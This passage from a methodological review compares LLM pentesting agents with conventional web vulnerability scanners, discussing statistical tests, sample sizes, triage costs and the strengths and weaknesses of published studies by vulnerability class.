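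A very small p-value can still come from an unfair comparison. In the April 2024 study, GPT-4 exploited 13 of 15 flaws and the conventional tools exploited none. All 13 discordant pairs favor the agent, and the exact p-value is about 0.0002, so luck is a poor explanation for the gap. But the test doesn't account for the CVE descriptions that only the agent could use, or for the agent's five attempts at each flaw. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited one flaw and the tools none, which gives a p-value of 1.

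### How many flaws a study needs

A p-value doesn't show how large the gap is. In the example, the agent leads by 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 points. The data are therefore consistent with both a lead too small to notice and one large enough to change which tool a company buys.

A larger study narrows the interval. To plan one, researchers need a guess at the gap, g, and at the share of flaws that will be discordant, d. The usual formula for the number of flaws, with an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, is:

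n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²))² / g²

With g = 0.12 and d = 0.28, the result is about 150 flaws. If the gap were the same but the two sides disagreed on only 16% of the flaws, 85 would be enough. The free program G*Power does a similar calculation, and *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains which values to enter. Here those are an odds ratio of 2.5 (20 divided by 8) and a discordant proportion of 0.28.

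The SQL injection protocol has only 60 flaws. Its invented results are 45 flaws for the agent with tools and 38 for the script, a gap of 12 points. A real study with 60 flaws would have about a 42% chance of finding such a gap significant, so it could easily miss the model's contribution. It could reliably detect only gaps of around 19 points or more. Researchers would need to test more applications or present the study as a pilot.

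False alarms need to be counted separately. Sun and colleagues had only 21 of Burp's false alarms to filter, so their 48% removal rate has an interval of 19% to 76%. They estimate that detecting a 10-point improvement would take about 200 false alarms.

These calculations assume that the flaws are independent, but flaws in the same application often aren't. If a scanner is logged out, it may miss five flaws behind the login page, so one mishap produces five discordant pairs. Researchers can allow for this by resampling whole applications. From a study of 30 applications, they draw 30 at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the gap. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the gaps gives the confidence interval. This method works badly with only three applications, however many flaws they contain.

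### Averaging an agent's runs

Repeated runs complicate the pairing. In the XBOW study by Dhakal and colleagues, Codex led Pi by 12 targets in the first pass and by 24 in the second, although neither agent had changed. The researchers applied McNemar's test to the first pass, so their p-value depends partly on which pass came first.

Pooling the runs is worse. Suppose the agent and the tools in the example each ran five times, and every run gave the same results as the first. Treating these as 500 separate pairs would give a split of 100 to 40 and a p-value below one in a million, even though the repeat runs added no evidence.

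A better method is to subtract the tools' detection rate from the agent's for each flaw. A flaw counts as +0.6 if the agent finds it in three of five runs and the tools never do, and as −0.6 if the agent finds it in two of five runs and the tools always do. The average over all flaws is the gap in recall that a user should expect from a single run. The p-value is how often, over thousands of trials that randomly flip the sign of each flaw's difference, the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. With one run per side, this is the exact McNemar test.

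Conde and colleagues recommend comparing the scores of whole runs instead. They advise reporting the mean and standard deviation, along with the p-value from Welch's t-test and Cohen's d for each pair of systems. Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that both systems vary equally. Cohen's d is an effect size that divides the gap between the averages by the typical spread between runs. A d above 0.8 counts as large by convention.

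One paper that compares PentAGI with Strix argues that agents are expensive to run, so a study may be limited to three runs per system and miss a real difference. PentAGI's F1 lead over Strix, for example, has a p-value of 0.058, just short of significance, but an effect size (d) of 2.17. The paper concludes that somebody who looked only at the p-value would dismiss a substantial difference as noise.

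A non-significant result doesn't show that two systems are equal. But with three runs per system, Cohen's d adds little to the t-test, because the t statistic is just d multiplied by 1.22. With three runs each, no d below about 2.3 can reach significance, and reliably detecting a d of 0.8 would take 26 runs per system. Estimates of d from so few runs also tend to be too high. The standard correction would reduce a d of 2.17 to about 1.7.

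Cohen's d is also a poor fit for comparing agents with scanners, because scanners' results barely vary between runs. If a scanner finds 60 flaws in every run and an agent averages 61 with a standard deviation of 1, d is 1.4, which is "large" by convention, for a difference of one flaw. The difference in flaws found, with its confidence interval, is more useful to a buyer. The t-test measures only the variation between runs, so a significant result suggests that the difference would recur on the same targets but doesn't show that it would appear on other applications.

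### Many comparisons and small classes

Conde and colleagues compare four setups in pairs on four measures, which gives 24 p-values. If all four setups performed the same and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would still be 71%.

The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is Bonferroni, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. *An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models* used this method, and one p-value rose from 0.022 to 0.124.

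Conde and colleagues report 24 p-values, eight of them below 0.05, and describe no correction for multiple comparisons. None of the eight would remain significant under either correction method. Chance alone would produce only one or two p-values below 0.05, so some of the differences are probably real, but three runs aren't enough to show which.

Correcting for multiple comparisons also requires a larger study. With six comparisons, the 150 flaws needed in the example rise to about 230. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models* (2026), which compared four models on intensive-care diagnoses, included this correction in its sample-size calculation. It set 18 percentage points as the smallest gap that mattered, divided the significance threshold by six and calculated that it needed 156 cases. The 18 points came from a pilot of 30 cases, but the discordant pairs reported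 from that pilot, 7 against 4, imply a gap of 10 points. If those counts describe the same two models as the 18-point gap, the usual formula gives about 440 cases.

The easiest solution is to name one main comparison beforehand, as the SQL injection protocol does, and either correct the others for multiple comparisons or label them exploratory.

Results for each class of flaw are exploratory in most studies because the classes are small, but readers need them. The 100 flaws in the example might break down like this:

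| Class | Both find | Agent only | Tools only | Neither finds | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection (40) | 30 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0.18 |
| XSS (30) | 12 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Broken access control (30) | 0 | 14 | 0 | 16 | 0.0001 |
| All (100) | 42 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 0.036 |

The agent's overall lead comes from access control. Without that class, the tools would be ahead by 50 flaws to 48. On SQL injection the tools lead by 37 to 32, but their results differed from the agent's on only nine flaws, which is too few to rule out luck.

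An average can hide this kind of split in real data too. The filter that Sun and colleagues tested kept all 36 real command injections and file inclusions that Burp reported, but only 5 of the 18 real SQL injections. All 10 false alarms it removed were also SQL injection reports, so it was mostly rejecting reports of that class whether or not they were real.

Small vulnerability classes also produce false patterns. In Dhakal and colleagues' results, Codex did worse with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5 on business logic flaws (10 of 14, down from 11) and on flaws that expose local files (6 of 12, down from 7). Each drop is a single attempt. One target can also have several labels, so a single failure can lower two scores.

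### What a validated finding costs

The cost per validated finding is calculated like the cost per success, but it also includes people's time. Many published figures leave that time out. Dhakal and colleagues, for instance, report only model fees, which is reasonable when a planted flag shows whether an attack worked. The owner of a real site has no flags or repaired copy to check against, so somebody has to check each report by hand. Sun and colleagues describe this work, called triage, as the most costly stage of managing vulnerabilities and the hardest to automate.

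The next table adds invented costs to the example, with a checker paid $90 an hour.

| | Agent | Conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Validated findings | 62 | 50 |
| False alarms | 8 | 90 |
| Duplicates | 10 | 20 |
| Model fees, machine time and licenses | $300 | $100 |
| Minutes to check one report | 15 | 12 |
| Total checking time | 20 hours | 32 hours |
| Cost of checking | $1,800 | $2,880 |
| Cost per validated finding, without checking | $4.84 | $2.00 |
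| Cost per validated finding, with checking | $33.87 | $59.60 |

The tools cost less than half as much as the agent before checking is included, but the agent is much cheaper once it is, because the tools' 90 false alarms take 18 hours to dismiss. The tools would be cheaper again if each of the agent's reports took more than about 28 minutes to check. That could happen, since a long and persuasive account of a flaw that doesn't exist may take longer to refute than a one-line alert. Researchers should therefore time the experts who review the reports.

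The protocol's 20 hours of tuning per side would also add $1,800 to each total in a single study, but a company that scans every week would spread that cost over many runs.

### What each side adds

Together, the agent and the tools in the example find 70 of the 100 flaws. Adding the agent to the tools finds 20 more flaws than the tools alone, and adding the tools to the agent finds 8 more than the agent alone. These gains are each side's marginal coverage.

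The agent and the tools differ more in cost per new flaw than in the number of new flaws they find. If a program discards reports of flaws that the other side has already found, adding the agent leaves 38 reports to check and costs $1,155, or about $58 per new flaw. Adding the tools leaves 118 reports and costs $2,224, or $278 for each of eight new flaws. The tools may still be worth adding if those eight flaws are serious.

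Marginal coverage can mislead when one side varies from run to run. The agent might have found some of the tools' eight flaws on a second attempt, just as Codex solved new XBOW targets on its second pass. To show that the tools add coverage, a study has to compare them with another run of the agent at a similar total cost. Likewise, an agent that adds 20 flaws to one default scan might add only a few to a thorough scan with a second account.

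### A decision rule fixed before the runs

Researchers who choose their measure after seeing the results can nearly always find one that favors their product. They can guard against this by writing down, before the first run, which result will support which conclusion. The rule below suits a study of about 100 to 150 flaws. Its 5-point margin is an example, and a company would set its own based on how much harm a missed flaw could do.

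| Verdict on the agent | Result that supports it |
|---|---|
| Superior | It finds at least 5 points more of the flaws, the 95% interval for the gap lies entirely above zero, at least half of its reports are real, and its cost per validated finding, with checking, is no higher than the tools'. |
| Worse | It finds at least 5 points fewer, and the interval lies entirely below zero. |
| No difference shown | The gap is under 5 points, or the interval includes zero. |
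| Complementary | Each side finds at least 5 flaws in 100 that the other misses in every run, and the two together find more than either would with the combined budget. |

"Complementary" can accompany any of the other verdicts because it concerns whether to use both the agent and the existing tool. If the agent finds significantly more flaws but fails on precision or cost, the report should state both facts and not use the word "superior".

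Failing to show a difference doesn't prove that the agent and the tool are equal. To claim they are equal, the whole interval would have to fall within 5 points of zero. That would take at least 430 flaws if the two disagreed as often as they do in the example.

The rule applies only if both sides had comparable information, budgets and tuning. The gap in the April 2024 result would pass the rule's test, but the result doesn't establish whether the agent is better.

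In the example, the agent counts as superior because it leads by 12 points with an interval of 2 to 22, about 89% of its reports are real (excluding duplicates), and its findings cost less. The agent and the tools also count as complementary if the agent keeps missing the tools' eight flaws in repeated runs and a second agent run would add fewer than eight. For SQL injection alone, the tools lead by 12.5 points, but the interval runs from 27 points in their favor to 2 points in the agent's, so the verdict is "no difference shown". A shop owner worried mainly about SQL injection would therefore have no grounds in this study for replacing SQLMap.

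## What the published comparisons show

Many scores have been published, but few come from an agent and a conventional tool doing the same job. Besides the Illinois group's work, three studies from 2026 ran Burp, ZAP or SQLMap beside a language model. In two of them, the models only evaluated requests that somebody else had written. In the third, the agent could read the application's source code, but the scanners could not. Most other studies compare agents with each other, with people, or with a vendor's own product.

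### Models that judge requests

*An Evaluation of the Semantic Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models*, from October 2026, comes closest to a direct comparison. It introduces PayloadSemBench, a benchmark that tests how well models understand attack inputs, and compares four models with conventional tools on 249 requests to the teaching applications DVWA and WebGoat. Of these, 117 exploited a flaw, 57 looked like attacks but didn't work, and 75 were ordinary. For each request, the model received the application's name, the address, the parameter, the payload and the type of attack, and had to decide whether the request was an exploitable attack.

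| Detector | Exploitable requests flagged (of 117) | Ordinary requests flagged (of 75) | Share of these alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burp Suite | 104 | 0 | 100% |
| ZAP | 90 | 56 | 62% |
| SQLMap | 17 | 0 | 100% |
| ModSecurity | 113 | 15 | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 112 | 23 | 83% |
| GLM 5.2 | 115 | 30 | 79% |
| Kimi K3 | 111 | 23 | 83% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 112 | 21 | 84% |

The models flagged 7 to 11 more exploitable requests than Burp, but only GLM 5.2's lead was significant after correction for multiple comparisons (McNemar's test, adjusted p = 0.011). The uncorrected p-values also show how many exploitable requests only the model or only Burp flagged, because just one split fits each value. Each model flagged 11 of the 13 exploitable requests that Burp missed. GLM 5.2 also flagged every exploitable request that Burp caught, while DeepSeek and Qwen each missed three of those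 and Kimi missed four.

The difference in false alarms is much clearer, though the researchers report no test of it. Qwen, the most careful of the four models, flagged 21 ordinary requests and Burp flagged none. Because all 21 disagreements go in the same direction, the exact p-value is about one in a million. A tester who added Qwen's verdicts to Burp's would detect 11 more real attacks but also get 21 false alarms.

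The experiment doesn't test agents, because the models never sent a request or saw a reply. They had to guess from the text alone whether an attack would succeed. ModSecurity, a free firewall with no language model, also works from the text, blocking requests that match a list of rules. It did about as well as the models, with fewer false alarms. The experiment therefore mostly measures how well a detector recognizes text that looks like an attack. That skill is useful for reading server logs, but it is only a small part of finding a flaw in an online shop.

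The models' misses fit this reading. Each of eight exploitable requests was missed by at least one model, so the researchers showed all eight to every model again and asked about the attack's type and purpose. For four of the eight, every model named the type correctly and explained the attack well, including those that had earlier called the request harmless. The researchers conclude that understanding and detection are partly separate abilities, but a simpler explanation is that a payload's text doesn't show what the server will do with it.

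SQLMap detected 17 of the 117 exploitable requests, but only 32 of the 117 were SQL injections, so its detection rate for those was 53%. That figure is hard to interpret because the researchers give the firewall's version and settings but not SQLMap's level or risk settings. SQLMap also tests a parameter with its own payloads rather than judging the ones it is given. DVWA has one page for each type of flaw, so many of the 32 requests probably went to the same few parameters, and a single lost login could account for several misses.

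That clustering also weakens the p-values above, which assume that the 117 requests are independent.

### The 57 look-alikes

The table and both rates leave out the 57 requests that looked like attacks but didn't work. ModSecurity flagged 45 of them, but the researchers don't report results on these requests for Burp, ZAP, SQLMap or the models. Counting those 45 as false alarms would lower the share of ModSecurity's alarms that were correct from 88% to 65%.

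A second October 2026 study by the same team suggests what would have happened. Sun and colleagues ran Burp and six models separately on 200 requests to DVWA and WebGoat before building the filter for Burp's alerts discussed earlier. The requests included 87 exploitable ones, 33 failed attacks and 80 ordinary requests, and this time the team counted look-alikes as negatives.

Burp flagged 70 of the 87 exploitable requests and 21 of the 113 non-exploitable ones. The models flagged between 83 and 87 of the exploitable requests, but also between 56 and 96 of the non-exploitable ones. Two models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2, were tested in both studies. DeepSeek's false positive rate rose from 31% in the first study to 50% in the second, and GLM's rose from 40% to 59%. The prompts and requests differed between the studies, so the look-alikes may not explain the whole increase.

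Burp went from no false alarms to 21, and these seem to come entirely from the failed attacks. Of the 21, 12 were for SQL injection, 4 for XSS, 4 for command injection (where input ends up in a command the server runs) and 1 for file inclusion. Burp also caught 18 real SQL injections. The set contains 30 SQL injection requests, so Burp apparently flagged all of them, whether or not they worked. Some of the alarms that the study counts as false may be correct, because a failed payload may have gone to a parameter that really was vulnerable.

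Whether Burp or the models score higher depends on the weight given to recall. On F1, Burp scores 0.79 and the best model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scores 0.74. On F3, which weights recall more heavily, all six models beat Burp's 0.80, and GLM 5.2 scores highest at 0.93. But flagging all 200 requests would score 0.89 on F3, so a high F3 on this set is weak evidence of skill.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the models can't replace a scanner by themselves. That is right for models that only read requests, but it is little evidence about an agent that can send a request, read the reply and try again.

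### Cross-site scripting, with source code on one side

In the RECEIPT study by Lyu and colleagues, an agent found 30 real XSS flaws in 50 current real-world applications, while none of the alerts from ZAP or YuraScanner turned out to be a real flaw. Of the 30 flaws, 24 were new, and maintainers have acknowledged 12 of those. The whole search cost at most $1,000, or about $33 per real flaw.

The gap is large, but the agent had the source code, a command line on the test server and the login details of every account, while ZAP and YuraScanner worked from outside. Lyu and colleagues explain that flaws behind logins and on hidden pages are hard to find from outside. That is a good reason to give an agent the code, but the difference in access also means this comparison doesn't test agents against scanners on equal terms.

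The agent also missed many flaws. Lyu and colleagues ran it on 45 applications with a known XSS flaw. It found the known flaw in 36% of them and a different XSS flaw in another 13%. It found nothing in about half of the applications, even though it had the code.

YuraScanner found nothing in this study, but in the two runs by Olsson and colleagues on the shop program osCommerce, it found 27 different XSS flaws in total, against 24 for their own scanner, SpiderSapien. Lyu and colleagues chose popular open-source projects, where other people have probably already scanned for the easy flaws. A scanner can look much better or worse depending on which kind of application a study uses.

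### Agents with no scanner beside them

Recent papers on agents often include no conventional tool as a baseline. Jaswal and Baghel name Burp, ZAP, Nuclei and SQLMap in their paper on AWE and praise SQLMap's performance on SQL injection, but they compare AWE only with the published results of MAPTA, another agent. The studies by Dhakal and colleagues and by Conde and colleagues also ran no scanner.

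On the 104 XBOW applications, AWE solved 54 (51.9%) and MAPTA solved 80 (76.9%). Jaswal and Baghel report that 15 defeated both, so the two agents together solved 89. MAPTA alone solved 35 and AWE alone solved 9, and a split that uneven has an exact p-value of about 0.0001. AWE was better in two classes:

| Class | Targets | AWE | MAPTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 23 | 20 | 13 |
| Blind SQL injection | 3 | 2 | 1 |
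| SQL injection | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Template injection | 13 | 7 | 11 |
| Command injection | 11 | 5 | 9 |

The abstract reports a gain of 33.3 percentage points on blind SQL injection, but the difference is one target. AWE's lead on XSS is more convincing. Across the whole benchmark, AWE solved only nine targets that the other system missed, so the XSS targets that only one system solved must have split 7 to 0, 8 to 1 or 9 to 2 in AWE's favor. The exact p-value is therefore between 0.016 and 0.065.

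AWE used a weaker model than MAPTA (Claude Sonnet 4 against GPT-5), so its XSS result probably comes from its fixed testing procedure. AWE is close to a scanner with a model inside it, and for XSS that seems to have worked better than giving a stronger model more freedom. Its full run cost $7.73 against MAPTA's $21.38 and used 2% as many tokens. (Jaswal and Baghel give 11 cents per solved target, but $7.73 divided by 54 solved targets is 14 cents.) Codex with GPT-5.5 has since solved 92% of XBOW per pass.

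Burp and ZAP don't suit a capture-the-flag contest, but leaving out SQLMap is harder to justify. Jaswal and Baghel also tested their agent on DVWA, including on time-based blind SQL injection, where it succeeded 70% of the time with its best model. SQLMap has a technique for that flaw, and running it on the same page would have taken little effort.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares the ARTEMIS agent with ten professional testers on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS came second in a ranking that rewarded severe and difficult findings. The abstract reports that 82% of its submissions were valid, which is 9 out of 11 from the better of two setups. The other setup had 6 valid submissions out of 11, and nine of the ten people had a higher share than either. The study didn't run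 any scanner on its own, so it can't rank agents against scanners. The testers did use Nuclei and SQLMap, among other programs, and the university scanned the network every month with Qualys, a commercial product. Scans had therefore probably missed the flaws that ARTEMIS found, though the university may have known about a few and left them unfixed. In follow-up trials, the weaker setup found an SQL injection that a human tester had reported, but only with the strongest of five levels of hints.

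### A contest over source code

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared models with conventional tools on finding flaws by reading code. It used 26 deliberately vulnerable Python applications with 676 hand-labeled flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but aren't. A finding counted if it named the right file, an acceptable type of flaw and a line within ten lines of the right place. The task did not require exploiting the flaws, and the rule-based tools were Semgrep, Snyk and SonarQube, which analyze code, so the results have no direct bearing on SQLMap, Burp or ZAP.

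| Scanner | Kind | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialized security product | 38.8% | 80.9% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model with file tools | 78.5% | 49.8% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Semgrep | Rules | 20.5% | 17.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialized, open source | 60.5% | 7.7% | 13.7 | 8.4 |

Pellew and Raza built Kolega.Dev, the tool that won their comparison. They disclose that they work for the company, and they have published their labels, scoring scripts and raw results so that others can check them. They chose F3 as the main score, which suits a product that finds many flaws and raises many false alarms. By their figures, Kolega.Dev found about 210 more real flaws than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and raised about 770 more false alarms, nearly four for each extra flaw. Kolega.Dev comes out ahead on F-scores with β above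 about 1.3, but by F1 it is sixth, behind five general models.

The paper describes three tiers, with specialized scanners above general models and general models above rule-based tools, and reports that this order holds under every weighting. Its figures contradict this. Kolega.Dev loses first place under F1, and the only other specialized scanner, the SecLab agent, scored below Semgrep and Snyk, which leaves Kolega.Dev as the only product in the top tier.

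The gap between general models and rule-based tools is more robust. All ten general models outscored the best rule-based tool on both F1 and F3, and they would do so for any β because they had higher precision and recall. The gap was especially wide for injection flaws: general models found 95% of SQL injections and 83% of command injections, while rule-based tools found 32% and 24%. The gap might be smaller under other conditions, because Pellew and Raza ran the rule-based tools on their default settings and used public teaching projects that may have been in the models' training data. The traps only partly guard against this, since a model that has memorized a project's flaws may also have memorized which suspicious code is safe.

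### Tests by companies with something to sell

Vendors' tests favor the vendor's own product, including when that product is a scanner. In *I built an AI hacker. It failed spectacularly*, Fuks (2025) describes building an autonomous testing agent and comparing it with her company's product, ULTRA RED, on DVWA and WebGoat. The agent found 1 flaw that let an attacker run code on the server, 1 SQL injection and 3 XSS flaws. ULTRA RED found 27, 14 and 41, respectively.

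Fuks doesn't name the model, describe the scoring or say how long she spent on the agent. ULTRA RED's total of 82 flaws is high for two teaching applications, and without a rule for deciding when two reports describe the same flaw, readers can't tell how many of the 82 are duplicates. She also says the agent was slower, cost more and made more mistakes, but gives no figures. An employee of a scanning company has little reason to build a good rival to its product, so the result shows only that one home-made agent did badly in August 2025.

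Her diagnosis, that models plan well but are bad at judging whether an attempt succeeded, is more useful than her numbers. Lyu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with better evidence, and their RECEIPT checks corrected the problem.

Synack has the opposite interest, because it sells penetration tests by an agent called Sara. In January 2026 it ran Sara on ten SQL injection exercises from PortSwigger's training site. Sara solved all ten at the first attempt, in 13 to 30 minutes each. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, and Synack picked the exercises. They are also public, so the model behind Sara may have been trained on text about them.

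Synack ran no conventional tool, although the exercises would have suited one. Judging by their titles, nine of the ten involve listing a database's contents, adding query results to a page or comparing pages that differ, all of which SQLMap does automatically. The tenth requires making the database contact another machine. SQLMap might have solved most of them faster than Sara, or had trouble with details such as the exact result each exercise requires. Running SQLMap on the same ten pages would have given a buyer more information than the 100% result.

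### Putting the two together

The October study by Sun and colleagues is the most careful test of using a model to remove a scanner's false alarms. Their best prompt removed 10 of Burp's 21 false alarms and also 16 of its 70 real findings. Precision rose from 77% to 83%, but F1 fell from 0.79 to 0.71. If each false alarm takes 12 minutes to dismiss, the filter saves two hours of work but loses 16 real flaws, which few site owners would accept.

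The test was repeated with ZAP, which by itself flagged 55 of the 87 exploitable requests and 27 that weren't exploitable. The filter removed 8 of the 27 false alarms and 7 of the 55 real findings, so precision rose from 67% to 72% and F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.62. All seven lost findings were command injections whose output didn't appear in the reply, and the model treated this lack of evidence as a sign that there was no flaw.

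The filter's success depended partly on details about the test applications in its prompt, which described the layout of DVWA's pages and warned about a crash message that WebGoat produces. Without that warning, the filter removed none of the five false alarms on WebGoat. The owner of a booking site would have to write equivalent notes for that site, and would need some confirmed flaws to base them on.

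The filter removed 10 false alarms when the model was given a new reply to each request, and 7 when it was given the reply that Burp had stored. Sun and colleagues also tried a script that searched the replies for telltale words. It labeled all 52 of the findings it covered as false, including the real ones, and they take this as proof that the filter needs a model's understanding. But a word search is a weak baseline. A better one would be a program that sends further requests, as SQLMap does for SQL injection.

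The filter kept only 5 of Burp's 18 real SQL injections. If SQLMap had tested those parameters and detected real injections at its PayloadSemBench rate of 53%, it would have kept nine or ten. This is a rough guess based on a different set of requests, and it doesn't cover how many of the 12 false alarms SQLMap would have removed. It is still a reason to try NodeZero's approach of leaving the decision to SQLMap.

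That second combination makes sense but has been measured very little. Neither Horizon3.ai nor the Illinois group, whose HPTSA agents could call SQLMap, published a comparison with a script that sends every input to SQLMap, so it is unknown how much the model contributed to their results.

### Which side the evidence favors, class by class

The comparisons differ most in the job they set and in what the conventional side was.

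| Comparison | Job | Targets | Conventional side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayloadSemBench | Judge written requests | 192 scored requests to DVWA and WebGoat | Burp, ZAP, SQLMap, ModSecurity | Models flagged more attacks than Burp, with 21 to 30 false alarms against 0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Judge written requests | 200 requests to the same applications | Burp, ZAP | Burp ahead on F1, models ahead on F3 |
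| Lyu and colleagues | Find and prove XSS | 50 current applications | ZAP, YuraScanner (part model) | 30 real flaws for the agent with source code, none for the scanners |
| Zhu and colleagues | Exploit | 14 public flaws in web applications | ZAP, Metasploit | 42% at pass@5 against 0%, but the agents could use ZAP and SQLMap |
| Jaswal and Baghel | Exploit | 104 XBOW applications | None | AWE 54, MAPTA 80 |
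| Lin and colleagues | Find and exploit | University network | None alone | Agent second among ten people and several agents |
| Pellew and Raza | Find flaws in code | 26 Python applications | Semgrep, Snyk, SonarQube | F3 of 73.0, 51.7 and 17.7 for product, best general model and best rules |
| Fuks | Find | DVWA and WebGoat | ULTRA RED | 82 for the vendor's product, 5 for its home-made agent |
| Synack | Exploit | 10 SQL injection exercises | None | 10 of 10 |

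For **SQL injection**, the evidence favors SQLMap for confirming a flaw in a known parameter. It raised no false alarms on the 75 ordinary requests, whereas the models raised at least 21 and the filter by Sun and colleagues threw out most of the real injections. Agents can exploit plain SQL injections, since AWE and MAPTA both solved all six on XBOW, but none of these studies ran SQLMap with thorough settings on the same flaws as an agent. It is unclear whether agents are better at finding the vulnerable parameter in a large site. ARTEMIS needed strong hints to find one, which is a bad sign, at least for 2025 models.

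The evidence for agents is strongest on cross-site scripting (XSS). Lyu and colleagues' system found 30 real flaws where ZAP and YuraScanner found none, and AWE solved 20 of 23 XSS targets with an older model. Both systems checked in a real browser whether the script ran. Without a browser, the model helps little with XSS. The filter for Burp's alerts removed none of the four false XSS alarms and discarded 3 of the 16 real ones. The evidence would be firmer if someone compared Burp Scanner with an agent that has no source code, using the same accounts and browser check for both.

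The published results don't show whether Burp or MAPTA is better at **command injection, file inclusion and template injection**, because nobody ran both on the same targets. Burp caught 36 real command injections and file inclusions in the set by Sun and colleagues, with five false alarms across the two classes, so it is decent at these on easy targets. MAPTA solved 9 of 11 command injections and 11 of 13 template injections on XBOW's harder targets. For a company that can hand over its source code, the RealVuln results are a reason to choose an LLM over a rule-based tool.

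Scanners are weak at finding **broken access control and business logic flaws**, and none of the studies in the table tested a scanner on them. Agents solve some, as plain Codex did on XBOW, and Jaswal and Baghel single out privilege escalation and business logic as areas where MAPTA did far better than their own agent. An agent that finds only a third of these flaws is still useful to a site owner, provided that somebody can check its reports.

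**Known flaws in popular products** are different because someone may already have written a test for them. None of the comparisons in the table scored Nuclei, and the only one that included Metasploit treated every flaw as unknown. The nearest evidence is the trial by Yu and colleagues, in which agents exploited far more flaws when given ready-made templates. A program that only runs templates would cost almost nothing to try first.
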